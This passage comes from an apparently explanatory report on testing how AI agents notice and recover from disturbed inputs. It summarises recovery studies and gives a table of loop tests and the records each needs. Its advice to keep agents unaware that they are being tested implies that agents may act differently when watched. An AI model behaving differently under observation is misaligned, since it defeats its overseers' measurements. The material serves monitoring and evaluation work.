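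Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task that it had completed without the disturbance. In 27 of these runs the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input. These records exclude every run in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered, so they don't show how often noticing helps. They also come from one of the more fragile models.

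The errors that remain in better models may be the hardest to notice. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones, such as setting up a problem wrongly. In its tests, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors within three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. These models are old, and the two percentages refer to different sets of errors. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing their own code, found that recovery depended mostly on the task. An agent's record on one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on another.

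Elaborate reflection may also hinder recovery. In Gupta's tests, agents that only acted and observed the results recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults, while agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance.

An agent's response to a problem depends on both the model and its harness, so the operator should test them together. The measured margin then reflects whether the agent notices the problem and what it does about it. The operator has to repeat the test after changing either the model or the harness, and should avoid telling the agent that it is being tested.

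### Choosing a tool and keeping the right records

The best tool depends on what returns around the loop and how much the operator already knows about the plant.

| Loop | Suitable tool | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adjusts one quantity, such as stock or a price | Gain and delay test | True value, reported value, order given and order carried out, each with its time |
| Several quantities affect one another | Combined tests; structured singular value if a linear model fits | The same for every quantity, from trials that disturb several at once |
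| A known machine relies on a learned sensor | Slope bound and small-gain theorem | Sensor estimates paired with true values |
| A reviewer corrects answers | Rates of correcting and spoiling | Verdict on the same answer before and after each review |
| An agent changes its tools, memory or goals | Dwell-time test and stability budget | Time and content of every change, and the deviation before and after it |
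| An institution retrains a model on results the model affects | Loop gain of retraining | Model version and the data that followed each release |

A stable loop varies little, so its ordinary records contain little information about how it would respond to a larger error. Fitting an equation to those records is therefore a poor substitute for disturbing the loop. Itkin withdrew an earlier analysis of this kind, which had mistaken a constant error for instability. When there was no delay, the present error and the "delayed" error were also the same number, so no amount of data could separate their effects.

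Itkin's experiment also shows how poor records can ruin a test. Its delays were mislabelled, responses were missing, and the records listed three faulty agents while the available code used one.

The later study of 400 questions kept every prompt, response and random seed. Even so, Itkin could not score some results as right or wrong, and 94% of those in the second half of the runs were refusals to answer. An operator therefore has to decide before the test how to count a refusal, a request for help or a handover to a person.

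Xu and colleagues found that when Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a disturbance, it used 73% more tokens on average. A few very long runs caused the increase, and the median barely changed. Recording the length of every run, rather than only the average, lets an operator find these long runs and check whether the agent was repeating the same correction.

Delays need similar care, because the stability budget of Eslami and Yu uses the largest total delay that can occur, including the time an agent takes to switch strategy, rearrange its components and revise its goals. An operator should therefore record the age of the information behind each action, as well as the model's response time. In the invented shop, a report that is usually two days old but four days old every December would look safe on a yearly average, but it would make the stock swing more widely throughout that month.
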